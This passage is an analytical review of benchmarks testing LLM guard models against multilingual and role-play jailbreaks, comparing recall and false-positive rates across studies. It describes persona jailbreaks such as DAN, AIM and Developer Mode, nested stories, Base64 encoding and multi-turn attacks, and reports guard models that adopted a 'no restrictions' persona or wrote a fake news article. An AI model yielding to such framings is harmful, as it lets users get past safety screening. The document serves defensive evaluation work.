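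MrGuard performed best. Yang and colleagues trained it on about 30,000 English examples and 6,000 in other languages. They used a language model to translate English prompts and rewrite them with local slang, places and foods, and introduced the less literal versions later in training. This ordering raised F1 by 1 to 2.3 points on three other multilingual tests. The scores of MrGuard and GuardReasoner, which both write out their reasoning, fell least when harmless text surrounded the request. MultiJail has no matching set of harmless prompts, so these results don't measure false-positive rates.

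### Why safety varies between languages

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied the causes more closely in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* They tested chatbots' own refusals, not guard models. They sent each of 315 MultiJail requests ten times in each of ten languages to 61 configurations from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families, which produced about 1.9 million responses.

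They analysed the responses with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions together. Here the chatbots are the students, and a safe response is a correct answer:

P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. θ is the chatbot's general safety, and δ adjusts it for the language. β is the difficulty of the request in English, γ is the general difficulty of the language, and τ is the extra difficulty of one particular request in that language. α measures how sharply the request separates safer chatbots from less safe ones.

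Suppose α is 1, θ is 2 and β is 0.5. In English the other terms are zero, so the chance of a safe response is σ(1.5) ≈ 82%. In another language, with δ at −0.2 and γ at 0.3, it falls to σ(1.0) ≈ 73%. If this request is also unusually hard in that language, with τ at 0.7, it falls to σ(0.3) ≈ 57%. A plain success rate would show the drop from 82% to 57% without separating these causes.

In 22 of the 61 configurations, including all 16 with Grok, the chatbot was less safe in English than in less widely used languages. Grok gave unsafe responses to 22.0% of the English requests and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. Failure to understand the question explains little of this difference, since only about 2% of Grok's responses showed signs of it.

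Poor translation explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but it mattered in some extreme cases. One MultiJail translation turned a request about hot-wiring a car into one about warming a car. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali found noticeable problems in 11% of 945 translations. They also examined 30 perfectly translated requests with extreme values of τ. In 12 of these, the subject was foreign to the culture or the request came across differently, for example as less threatening. That sample is too small to establish culture as a general cause.

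These percentages don't apply to guard models, which label text instead of answering it. But the translation errors do affect guard tests that use MultiJail. If a mistranslated prompt asks how to warm a car, a guard model is right to pass it, but the test counts a miss.

### What a test of role-play across languages would need

No one appears to have published a test of guard models on the same requests, both plain and in role-play, in several languages. Shan and Yang changed the requests as well as the disguise, and Yang and colleagues used no fiction. *PGuard* covers jailbreaks and languages on separate benchmarks.

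A proper test needs four scores for each pair of languages. Suppose a guard model flags 90% of plain harmful requests and 80% of harmful stories in English, and 75% of plain harmful requests and 45% of harmful stories in Thai. The story framing lowers the rate by 10 points in English and 30 in Thai, so the combined drop is 20 points larger than the separate effects of language and framing would predict. Testing harmless stories in both languages would show whether the model flags more Thai fiction in general.

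PolyGuard's translations of WildGuard's data may already include some of the prompts needed to study role-play in other languages. Researchers could report results for the plain and disguised prompts separately in each language. This would take little work, but it wouldn't isolate role-play any better than WildGuard's English results do.

Translated test sets also leave out requests that people would write differently in their own language. A Hindi speaker might borrow a character from a television serial or use slang that no English prompt contains. Machine translation can flatten a character's voice, which is part of what makes a persona or story convincing. Native speakers could write the prompts instead, but then the requests would no longer match across languages. Zhang and colleagues describe this problem in LinguaSafe, a test set in 12 languages, where only a fraction of the prompts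 are native and those have no matching versions in the other languages. A compromise would be to give native speakers the same list of harmful requests and ask them to write each one both plainly and as a story.

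## Independent tests on role-play prompts, 2025 to 2026

Many of the results so far come from people presenting their own guard model or training method. WildGuard's makers, for example, wrote the test on which it did best. Researchers with less at stake have since compared guard models more widely. Of the four main comparisons from 2025 and 2026, three introduce no guard model and one introduces a rival to Llama Guard 4. All four include role-play prompts, but none reports scores for the same requests in plain form, so they are better evidence of which guard models catch more role-play prompts than of how much role-play lowers recall.

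### Ten guard models on 1,445 prompts

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guard models on 1,445 English prompts, of which he labeled 935 harmful and 510 harmless. He works at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, and was not promoting a product. The harmful prompts consist of 700 jailbreaks from two public collections, 100 plain requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark, and 135 new prompts. All but ten of the harmless prompts come from ordinary conversations.

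| Guard model | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts passed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 82.0% | 91.2% | 85.3% |
| WildGuard, 7B | 78.0% | 91.8% | 82.8% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3, 8B | 77.1% | 88.0% | 81.0% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 57.6% | 64.1% | 59.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2, 5B | 49.9% | 65.7% | 55.5% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 44.9% | 94.3% | 62.4% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard, 8B | 44.8% | 89.8% | 60.7% |
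| ShieldGemma, 9B | 32.2% | 95.9% | 54.7% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 21.8% | 97.3% | 48.4% |
| Llama Guard, 7B, community version | 4.5% | 99.4% | 38.0% |

Llama Guard 3's accuracy of 48.4% hides how differently it treated the two groups:

accuracy = (0.973 × 510 + 0.218 × 935) / 1,445 ≈ 48.4%

It passed nearly every harmless prompt but missed almost four in five harmful ones. A model that flagged every prompt would score 935/1,445, or 64.7%, and beat seven of the ten models.

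This weakens Young's suggestion that smaller guard models may generalise better. The 1B Llama Guard 3 has a higher accuracy than the 8B version, but it failed to pass 36% of the harmless prompts. Its accuracy is probably higher only because it flags more often and two thirds of the prompts count as harmful. The two ShieldGemma models support his suggestion better. The 2B version caught 13 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than the 9B version and passed only 1.6 points fewer of the harmless ones.

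### Collected jailbreaks without a harmful request

On average, the guard models missed 45.9% of the jailbreaks from one collection and 45.0% from the other. They missed between 7.8% and 24.4% of JailbreakBench's plain requests, depending on the category. Young adds that the prompts most models got wrong were mainly role-play jailbreaks, such as the DAN persona, and requests presented as research.

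The collected jailbreaks and the plain requests are different prompts about different things, so the difference may not be the effect of the personas. One of Young's tables also lists the two collections as having 500 and 200 prompts, while another lists 401 and 299. Both pairs add up to 700, so the discrepancy doesn't change the overall scores, but it makes each collection's average less certain.

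A more serious problem is that some of the collected jailbreaks may contain nothing harmful. The larger collection, from TrustAIRLab, holds 15,140 prompts from December 2022 to December 2023, of which 1,405 count as jailbreaks, according to a summary on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source projects. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) quotes from two of those 1,405. One asks the chatbot to act as a mentor for people learning to code, and the other asks for a travel itinerary with packing advice.

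Young labeled every prompt he took from this collection as one to refuse, and he doesn't describe adding a harmful question to any of them. Many are probably templates like the Bruno prompt with its question left blank, so a guard model that looks for harmful content loses points for correctly letting them through.

This could explain part of the gap between the guard models. Llama Guard 3 should pass a prompt that sets up a persona but makes no request, while WildGuard may count a familiar template as a sign of harm in itself. So Young's ranking partly reflects whether a guard model flags the persona itself.

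It can't explain the whole gap. In *DecipherGuard*, the same 8B version of Llama Guard 3 caught about 76% of disguised harmful requests, excluding encoded and translated ones. That is far above 21.8%, and the exclusion may not fully account for the difference. Young's set-up could also have lowered the score.

### The 145 new prompts

Young wrote 145 new prompts because public ones may have been in the guard models' training data. Every model he reports on was less accurate on the new prompts than on the public ones. Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% to 33.8%.

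Part of this drop in accuracy comes from the mix of prompts. Of the 1,300 public prompts, 500 are harmless, but only ten of the new ones are, so a model that labels nearly every prompt safe is less accurate on the new set even if its recall stays the same.

Young's figures are detailed enough to estimate recall instead. Llama Guard 3 8B labeled 24.8% of the new prompts correctly, or 36 of 145. If it passed all ten harmless ones, it caught 26 of the 135 harmful ones, which is 19%. If it passed none of them, it caught 36, or 27%. The same reasoning gives these ranges for other models:

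| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard, 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 83–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3, 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2, 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

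The three best models did get worse at detection, losing at least 30 points of recall. Llama Guard 3's recall hardly changed, so nearly all of its 26-point drop in accuracy comes from the mix of prompts. Young recommends Granite Guardian 3.2 for its small drop, but it caught only half of the public prompts to begin with.

The new prompts tell us little about role-play, however. More than half of them present the request as business or research:

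| Kind of new prompt | Number | Missed, average |
|---|---|---|
| Business framing | 28 | 87.3% |
| Research framing | 47 | 73.8% |
| Borderline questions | 10 | 87.8% |
| Emotional pressure | 10 | 82.2% |
| Complex scenarios | 10 | 81.1% |

The research prompts are close to hypotheticals. Only the complex scenarios clearly involve fiction, and Young prints two of those ten prompts. In one, a novelist wants to know how a character would create a new identity. In the other, a game character has to make an unnamed chemical compound. The 81.1% average is therefore his study's closest result for stories, but it rests on ten prompts, and the eight he doesn't print may not be stories.

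The labels are also debatable. Prompts that count as harmful include a question about which household chemicals people should never mix, a request for a late refund after a grandmother's death, and a question about how a company detects gradual damage to its machinery. Young reports almost perfect agreement between annotators (a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is complete agreement), but they could have agreed on what the prompt's author was pretending to want. A guard model has only the text, and as written, most of these requests are safe for a chatbot to answer.

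### Whether the guard models had seen the test

Young suggests two possible reasons the guard models did worse on new prompts. They may have learned the style of public benchmarks too closely, or their training data may have included the benchmark prompts themselves, which researchers call contamination. He concedes that his results can't prove contamination.

Qwen3Guard could have been trained on the public benchmarks, since Alibaba released it in 2025 and much of the public test data is from 2022 and 2023. Its recall also fell the most on the new prompts. But the new prompts differ from the public ones in style, subject and the reliability of their labels, and any of these differences could lower recall in a model that was never trained on the benchmarks.

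A guard model can benefit from earlier examples of a persona template even if they don't include the exact test prompts. Chang and colleagues built a system that compares each prompt with examples in its memory. In one experiment, the memory started empty and the system added jailbreaks it had missed. It reached nearly 100% detection for two well-known personas, AIM and Developer Mode, after a small number of examples, because prompts built on the same template are so alike.

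This kind of familiarity helps against reused templates, but a score on old templates is a poor guide to how the guard model will handle a new story. A tester could check for this by pairing the same harmful requests with new personas. If recall fell only on the new personas, familiarity with the old templates would probably explain the difference.

### The wording of the instructions

Each maker recommends its own template for the instructions in a guard model's input. To see how much this matters, Young ran five guard models with seven different templates on all 1,445 prompts:

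| Guard model | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Accuracy with its own template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 85.8% | 86.8% | 85.8% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3, 8B | 81.1% | 82.3% | 81.1% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 59.1% | 62.4% | 60.2% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard, 8B | 54.3% | 61.1% | 60.4% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 48.6% | 69.3% | 63.2% |

ShieldGemma's accuracy varied by 20.7 points depending on the template. It was lowest with a short generic template and highest with one in the style of Prompt Guard, Meta's jailbreak detector. This fits Google's warning that ShieldGemma is sensitive to wording. Accuracy barely changed between templates for Qwen3Guard and Granite Guardian, and neither did best with its own template.

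Young takes Qwen3Guard's steady performance as evidence that it understands harm rather than matching patterns. That seems too generous, since the model missed about two thirds of the new harmful prompts. Its performance could still depend on how a request is worded even if rewording its instructions has little effect.

He didn't repeat the experiment with Llama Guard 3 8B or ShieldGemma 9B, whose low recall most needs an explanation. He also reports only accuracy, so it's unclear whether ShieldGemma caught more harmful prompts with the better template or wrongly flagged fewer harmless ones.

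### Guard models that answer the request

Two of the guard models sometimes replied to a prompt instead of classifying it. Young counted such replies in 13.6% of Nemotron Safety Guard's outputs and 11.1% of Granite Guardian 3.2's. He calls this "helpful mode" and attributes it to the general chatbots that developers turn into guard models.

Role-play prompts can lead a guard model to carry out a request instead of only classifying it. When one user proposed a role-play and claimed to be a VIP customer with unlimited returns, Nemotron answered as the shop assistant. Given a persona with no rules, it adopted the persona and said it had no restrictions. Granite Guardian wrote a complete fake news article for a user who said it was for a journalism class.

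Young considers this more dangerous than an ordinary miss, because the guard model itself writes harmful text. In most systems, though, users never see the guard model's output, so the greater risk is probably that the operator's software can't find a label and lets the prompt through.

This choice matters a lot for Granite Guardian 3.2, which flagged 49.9% of the harmful prompts and, according to Young's error analysis, explicitly passed only 12.5%. For the remaining 38% or so, the model must have given no verdict that his program could read. An operator who blocks every prompt without a clear "safe" would stop 87.5% of the harmful prompts, but also 34.3% of the harmless ones.

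Young identified the long replies automatically and checked only a sample by hand. His templates may also have made the problem more common. Operators can avoid it by reading only the probabilities of the permitted labels, as ShieldGemma's scoring formula does. The model then cannot write a reply, although a persona could still push it towards the wrong label.

### Templates joined to harmful questions

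In *SoK*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of blank templates. "SoK" stands for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey common in computer security. The researchers, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Renmin University of China, did not introduce a new guard model in this paper.

They took 1,000 prompts from JailbreakHub, which draws on the same collection of in-the-wild jailbreaks as Young's test. But here each template comes with a question from a list of forbidden questions, so the prompts contain a harmful request. They used each guard model to screen prompts before they reached the chatbot Llama-3-8B-Instruct and, in separate runs, to check the chatbot's replies. GPT-4o scored the replies from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack.

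| Guard model | Prompts the guard model missed | Successful attacks, prompts checked | Successful attacks, replies checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Llama Guard, 2023 | 56.3% | 6.2% | 6.1% |
| WildGuard | 3.3% | 0.4% | 2.0% |
| GuardReasoner | 0.9% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| Prompt Guard, first version | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |

Of the four comparisons, this one gives the clearest results on persona templates. The original Llama Guard missed more than half of the prompts, while WildGuard missed one in thirty. GuardReasoner did slightly better than WildGuard but added much more delay because it writes out its reasoning.

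Llama Guard's recall also overstates how much it helped. It flagged 437 of the 1,000 prompts, but the number of successful attacks only fell from 78 to 62, because the chatbot would have refused most of the flagged prompts anyway. The prompts that worked on the chatbot seem to have been harder than average for Llama Guard to detect.

WildGuard missed a larger share of harmful replies than of prompts. Without a guard model, 78 replies counted as successful attacks. When WildGuard checked the replies, 20 still got through, or about 26%, whereas it missed 3.3% of the prompts. Llama Guard let 61 replies through, or about 78%. These percentages are rough because they rest on only 78 replies and the chatbot may have answered differently in each run. Still, they suggest that a persona prompt with its harmful question intact can be easier to recognise than the reply, perhaps because the template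 is recognisable.

Prompt Guard caught all of these persona prompts, but it detects attempts to override a chatbot's rules. It missed 94% of the harmful requests that another attack split into innocent-looking parts, and all of the plain requests in Bengali. Its perfect score on personas doesn't show that it detected the forbidden question, and it might also flag the same templates with a harmless question.

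Wang and colleagues measured false positives on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look suspicious, but didn't test harmless personas. Their normalised scores imply a false-positive rate of at least 12% for WildGuard and at least 5% for the original Llama Guard. WildGuard had much higher recall but also raised more false alarms.

The same guard models did far worse when the attack took several turns. In one such attack, WildGuard missed 98 of 100 conversations and the original Llama Guard missed all of them. The attack doesn't have to use a persona, so this is only indirect evidence about role-play that a user builds up gradually.

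### Eighteen guard models on TRACE

In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 18 guard models, including newer ones such as YuFeng-XGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard. Most of the researchers work at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia, and the rest work at the oil company Aramco. They were not promoting a guard model. They acknowledge a gift from Google, which makes ShieldGemma, but ShieldGemma did badly in their test.

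Their 1,993 prompts are in English and Chinese. The harmful ones come from the S-Eval benchmark, which applies ten attack strategies to its requests, and the harmless ones come from WildChat. At least three of the strategies involve role-play or a similar framing. One uses jailbreak templates, another nests characters in several layers of story, and a third hides the request inside a writing task or a talk. Three large language models labeled the data by majority vote. People relabeled 1,000 items, and agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.84.

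These are the F1 scores on all the prompts and on chatbots' final replies:

| Guard model | Prompts | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, 7B | 39.9 | 34.7 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 73.1 | 66.0 |
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 66.5 | 62.9 |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 60.5 | 57.9 |
| WildGuard, 7B | 86.4 | 69.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B | 87.0 | 81.4 |
| YuFeng-XGuard, 8B | 88.3 | 86.1 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 88.4 | 83.6 |
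| PolyGuard, 8B | 91.2 | 84.2 |

The ranking is similar to Young's, with Qwen3Guard and WildGuard well ahead of Llama Guard and ShieldGemma. Llama Guard 4 again scores below Llama Guard 3, as it did in several languages. But the comparison may favour YuFeng-XGuard, because some of S-Eval's creators also worked on that model.

Wu and colleagues chart F1 for each attack strategy but give exact numbers only for encryption, which turns the request into a code such as Base64. Encryption lowered scores the most, to an F1 of zero for WildGuard and 4.6 for PolyGuard. Templates, nested stories and writing tasks lowered scores less, though a guard model could still miss many of the stories.

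Two of their examples are more informative. In one, a user describes a persona that follows no rules, then asks which psychological strategies people might misuse to intimidate others. YuFeng-XGuard classified the prompt as safe. According to its explanation, the prompt tried to get around the chatbot's rules but did not explicitly request anything harmful. The annotators had marked the prompt unsafe, quoting the persona's instructions as evidence rather than the question. If the guard model's task is to find harmful content, its answer is defensible.

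The other example is a comic piece of creative writing with crude sexual material, which gpt-oss-safeguard labeled safe as harmless humour. Here the fiction did affect the verdict, although people could disagree about how harmful the piece is.

Explanations like these might help an operator tell whether a guard model reacted to the persona or to the request. Wu and colleagues tested this by comparing the explanations with the phrases the annotators had quoted. The best overlap score on prompts was only 11.7%. The measure is strict, since an explanation that paraphrases the right phrase would also score low, but the result gives operators no reason to rely on the explanations.

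### Two opposite results for ShieldGemma

In Young's test, ShieldGemma missed most of the harmful prompts and hardly ever flagged a harmless one. On TRACE, it flagged far too many harmless prompts. Wu and colleagues show its error rates only in a chart, but the F1 score and their statement that false positives were much more common than misses set limits on them. For the 9B model:

| | Young | TRACE |
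|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts flagged | 32.2% | 59–81% |
| Harmless prompts flagged | At most 4.1% | At least 41% |

The smaller ShieldGemma did even worse on TRACE. Its F1 was 49.4, while flagging every prompt would score about 70. By the same calculation, it must have missed at least 39% of the harmful prompts and flagged a larger share of the harmless prompts than of the harmful ones. Its labels were therefore worse than random guesses, so calling it too strict is misleading.

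The prompts probably aren't the main reason for the disagreement. Both tests took their harmless prompts from ordinary chatbot conversations or similar messages, so one set is unlikely to cause ten times as many false alarms as the other.

The test set-up is a more likely cause. ShieldGemma checks one principle at a time, so the tester has to decide how many principles to use and how to combine the answers. Suppose it wrongly answers "Yes" to 12% of questions about harmless prompts. A tester who asks a single general question would see a false-positive rate of 12%. If the tester instead asks about all four principles and flags a prompt after any "Yes", the rate rises to 1 − 0.88⁴ ≈ 40%, assuming the errors are independent.

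The threshold and the template's wording also affect ShieldGemma's results. Young read the model's written answer and found that a new template could change the 2B model's accuracy by 20 points. Wu and colleagues don't describe their template or threshold for ShieldGemma. They report that the 2B and 9B models had exactly the same F1 on encrypted prompts and on the replies to them, in both English and Chinese. Two models would rarely match this closely unless both gave the same answer nearly every time.

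Neither test therefore reliably estimates how ShieldGemma would handle a story or a persona. An operator would have to test it with the exact template, principles and threshold they plan to use.

### Llama Guard 4 on two famous personas

Chang and colleagues at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany introduced GuardrailAgent, a system that checks prompts and replies against a growing store of known jailbreaks, and compared it with Llama Guard 4. They counted an attack as detected if the guard model flagged either the prompt or the reply. This gives the model more chances to detect an attack than checking only the prompt, as Prompt Guard does.

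| Guard model | WildJailbreak | AIM persona | Developer Mode persona | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 54.0% | 49.0% | 64.8% | 0.1% |
| Prompt Guard, first version | 43.8% | 100% | 100% | 0.6% |
| OpenAI's moderation API | 49.2% | 55.2% | 40.4% | 2.2% |
| GuardrailAgent | 87.5% | 100% | 100% | 1.6% |

In Young's test, Llama Guard 4 missed half of the AIM prompts and a third of the Developer Mode prompts, although both persona templates had been public for years when Meta released the model. Unlike most of the jailbreaks in the test, these templates came with harmful instructions, so the lack of a harmful request can't explain the misses.

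The prompts in WildJailbreak are probably machine-written mixtures of several tactics, since the dataset comes from the paper that introduced WildTeaming, though Chang and colleagues describe it as more than 2,000 jailbreaks from real conversations. The 54.0% result covers disguised requests in general.

The harmless prompts are unusually useful because 100 of the 1,000 are role-plays, such as one that casts the chatbot as a museum curator designing an activity for schoolchildren. Llama Guard 4 flagged one of the 1,000 prompts, so it flagged at most one role-play. Prompt Guard flagged at most six role-plays, so neither classifier treats every assigned role as an attack. But a language model wrote these role-plays under instructions to keep them legal and harmless, and they contain no villains or crimes, so a horror fiction site could see many more false positives.

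GuardrailAgent's own results on the two personas are less impressive than they look, because its store of known jailbreaks includes the collection both templates come from and so probably contained them. The store also contributed to its false alarms. A harmless prompt about mentoring interns at a software company matched the "coding mentor" jailbreak, which itself contains no harmful request.

The experiment also tested whether checking the reply makes up for missing the prompt. Chang and colleagues selected the jailbreaks that had produced unsafe replies from ChatGLM3-6B, an older chatbot. Llama Guard 4 missed 40.8% of these prompts, and when it then checked the replies to the missed prompts, it flagged only 13.7% of them:

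0.592 + 0.408 × 0.137 ≈ 0.648

The second check raised detection from 59.2% to 64.8%. If the guard model classifies a prompt as safe, that prompt may also lead it to classify the reply as safe, but the replies could also have been hard to classify on their own.

For attacks on GPT-3.5, the paper lists Llama Guard 4's detection rate as 69.4% on prompts alone and 69.1% on prompts and replies together. The combined rate can't be lower under the paper's definition, so there must be a small error.

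### Results on role-play prompts alone

The table below leaves out TRACE, which has no exact role-play scores, and WildJailbreak, which mixes tactics. Young's averages appear to cover nine of his ten models, and some of the prompts counted as not flagged had no readable verdict. The number of prompts behind his first average is uncertain because his tables are inconsistent.

| Test | Role-play prompts | Guard model | Flagged |
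|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 401 or 500 collected jailbreaks, many of them personas, some perhaps with no harmful request | Average | 43.1% |
| Young | 10 complex scenarios, at least two of them fiction | Average | 15.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1,000 collected templates with harmful questions | Llama Guard, 2023 | 43.7% |
| Wang and colleagues | The same 1,000 | WildGuard | 96.7% |
| Wang and colleagues | The same 1,000 | GuardReasoner | 99.1% |
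| Wang and colleagues | The same 1,000 | Prompt Guard, first version | 100% |
| Chang and colleagues | AIM persona with harmful requests | Llama Guard 4, prompt or reply | 49.0% |
| Chang and colleagues | Developer Mode persona with harmful requests | Llama Guard 4, prompt or reply | 64.8% |
| Chang and colleagues | Both personas | Prompt Guard, first version | 100% |
| Chang and colleagues | 100 harmless role-plays | Llama Guard 4 | At most 1% |

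## Risk categories that do not match

Guard models lost points in Young's test for passing personas that contained no harmful request. They can also lose points when a benchmark counts a kind of harm outside their own risk categories. Suppose a customer writes to a bakery's chatbot, "Your bread is stale and you are an idiot." A dataset of toxic comments would probably label this message unsafe. Llama Guard 4 has no category for insults, so "safe" is the right answer under Meta's rules, but a test using that dataset would count it as a miss.

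On a mixed test set, the reported recall is an average over both kinds of harm:

reported recall = *s* × recall on listed harms + (1 − *s*) × recall on other harms

A guard model's reported recall depends on the share of harmful items that fall under its own categories. For example, a hypothetical model that flags 90% of the harmful items in its categories and 5% of other harmful items would have a reported recall of 81.5% if that share is 90%, but only 39% if it is 40%.

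Inan and colleagues point out that two policies can list the same category of harm but set different thresholds for what they allow. ServiceNow considers categories so incompatible that *AprielGuard* compares guard models only on whether they label an item safe or unsafe. This avoids having to match categories, but it doesn't help a guard model that has no category for the harm in question.

### What each list covers

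Starting with Llama Guard 2, Meta replaced its six original categories with hazards defined by MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes shared benchmarks. The last column below matters because insults and profanity make up much of some test sets.

| Guard model | Risk categories | Insults and profanity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Violence and hate, sexual content, criminal planning, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm | Slurs only |
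| Llama Guard 2 | Violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, specialised advice, privacy, intellectual property, indiscriminate weapons, hate, self-harm, sexual content | Not listed, apart from hate |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) and 4 | The same eleven, plus defamation, elections and code interpreter abuse | Not listed, apart from hate |
| ShieldGemma | Dangerous content, harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit information | Harassment listed, profanity only in training |
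| WildGuard | Thirteen categories under privacy, misinformation, harmful language and malicious uses | Under harmful language |
| Granite Guardian | General harm, social bias, violence, profanity, sexual content, unethical behaviour, jailbreaking | Profanity listed |
| Qwen3Guard | Violence, non-violent crime, sexual content, personal information, self-harm, unethical acts, political topics, copyright, jailbreaking | Under unethical acts |

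Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard have a category for jailbreaking, so flagging a persona prompt can be correct under their own categories even when the prompt requests nothing harmful. Llama Guard has no such category. Granite Guardian's result also depends on which risk the tester selects.

Inan and colleagues measured how much a mismatched list of risk categories hurt the first Llama Guard's performance. On OpenAI's moderation set, its AU-PRC (the area under the precision-recall curve) was 0.837 with Meta's categories and 0.847 with OpenAI's. Adding descriptions and a few examples raised it to 0.872, a larger gain than changing the categories alone. But AU-PRC only measures how well a model ranks items, so the list could have had a larger effect on recall at a fixed threshold.

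### When a violent story breaks the rules

Suppose a user asks for a duel scene in which a soldier loses an arm. The scene describes the wound at length and contains nothing a reader could use to hurt anyone. Whether a guard model should flag it depends on the policy.

Under the first Llama Guard's definition of violence, a statement is inappropriate if it encourages violence or "could help people plan or engage in violence". The duel does neither, so it should pass. The definition doesn't mention fiction, but it is based on what a text might lead people to do, so it allows most violent stories. The sexual content category is stricter because it covers any sexually explicit statement. An erotic story would violate it even if the characters were clearly fictional.

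The self-harm category is harder to apply to a story. If someone expresses an intent to harm themselves, a reply that doesn't link to health resources is a violation, "even if entirely supportive". Meta doesn't explain whether this applies when the person is a character in a role-play. A strict reader would count a sympathetic reply to that character as a violation unless it included those links, and that reading may be safer if a real teenager is playing the character.

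Google's violence definition, in *ShieldGemma*, treats content as unsafe if it is shocking or gratuitous, for example if it shows extreme injury "without historical or educational context". It also makes exceptions for medical and scientific context and for hunting, food processing and cultural practices, but not for fiction, so the duel violates the definition if it is applied literally. Google trained ShieldGemma on this definition but left it out of the four principles it published for operators. The scene is probably safe under those four, since the nearest principle covers content that harms people and gives examples such as access to firearms and instructions for suicide.

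The principle on sexual content permits medical and scientific terms "related to human anatomy or sex education". This exception covers biology lessons, but a user might also exploit it by pretending to be a teacher. A guard model that applies the rule correctly could therefore pass a hypothetical prompt with a false educational purpose.

Some platforms have rules for fiction. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected social media rules, and the one on child sexual abuse material covers "fictional or AI-generated depictions", so presenting the material as a story does not exempt it. For the duel, by contrast, a dataset whose labels follow Google's violence definition would count the first Llama Guard's answer as a miss even though the model had followed its own policy exactly.

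### GuardBench pools 40 datasets

In 2024, Elias Bassani and Ignacio Sanchez published GuardBench, which combines 40 safety datasets to compare guard models on a wider range of data. They tested 13 models on it. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) notes that Bassani and Sanchez acknowledged the lack of "a generally accepted taxonomy of unsafe content". A message can therefore count as unsafe in one dataset but be allowed under the rules of another.

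Pooling 40 datasets makes the result depend less on any one set of labels, but it also tends to favor guard models with broad lists of risk categories. According to IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*, the top four Granite Guardian models scored 85% or 86%, while the models from Nvidia and Meta in the top ten scored between 76% and 82%. IBM was reporting on its own product, though it didn't run the benchmark. Granite Guardian's broader categories and better detection of harms that every model lists could each explain part of its lead, but a pooled score doesn't show how much each contributed.

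Another approach is to relabel the data. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) introduced GuardZoo, which relabels 32,460 samples from nine sources using one list of 15 categories. Several language models checked the labels, and people settled the difficult cases. The sources include WildGuard's data, ToxicChat and S-Eval, all of which contain disguised requests. A common list removes contradictions between the datasets, but each guard model still has its own list, so some would be marked wrong for following their own.

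### POLY-GUARD's rules from eight domains

Kang and colleagues built their POLY-GUARD benchmark from written rules instead of existing datasets. The benchmark, which is unrelated to the multilingual PolyGuard models, draws on more than 150 policy documents from eight domains: social media, human resources, finance, law, education, code generation, cybersecurity and general regulation. A software agent collected the documents, and GPT-4o helped turn them into more than 400 risk categories and 1,000 specific rules.

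For each rule, the researchers had a language model with weak safety training write examples that break it, then had each example rewritten as a harmless one on the same topic. This produced more than 100,000 items, about half of them unsafe. Two of the researchers work at Virtue AI, an AI security company, but none of the 19 guard models they tested is Virtue AI's.

These are some of the recall figures:

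| Guard model | Social media, messaging | Finance | Law | EU data protection rules | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 22.9% | 13.5% | 6.4% | 9.8% | 46.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 36.3% | 82.8% | 86.6% | 60.2% | 86.2% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 49.4% | 49.0% | 49.2% | 24.5% | 69.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 54.8% | 60.6% | 65.8% | 3.4% | 75.9% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 2.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 40.0% |
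| ShieldGemma, 9B | 29.6% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 4.6% | 51.9% |
| WildGuard | 85.1% | 77.1% | 63.8% | 90.2% | 86.2% |
| Granite Guardian, 3B | 81.6% | 86.0% | 74.3% | 87.8% | 90.0% |

ShieldGemma's zeros on finance and law are what one would expect, because none of its four principles covers insider trading or forged evidence. The zeros don't show that the model fails at a task it was designed for, but an operator who has to catch such requests needs another guard model.

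Llama Guard 2's high recall in law is misleading, because its F1 there was only 62.2%. From F1 and recall one can work out precision:

precision = F1 × recall / (2 × recall − F1) = 0.622 × 0.866 / (1.732 − 0.622) ≈ 48.5%

With equal numbers of safe and unsafe items, this implies that the model also flagged about 92% of the harmless legal texts. A likely reason is the MLCommons hazard "specialised advice", which covers legal and financial advice. If so, the model was applying its own hazard list, and this time the mismatch caused false alarms rather than misses.

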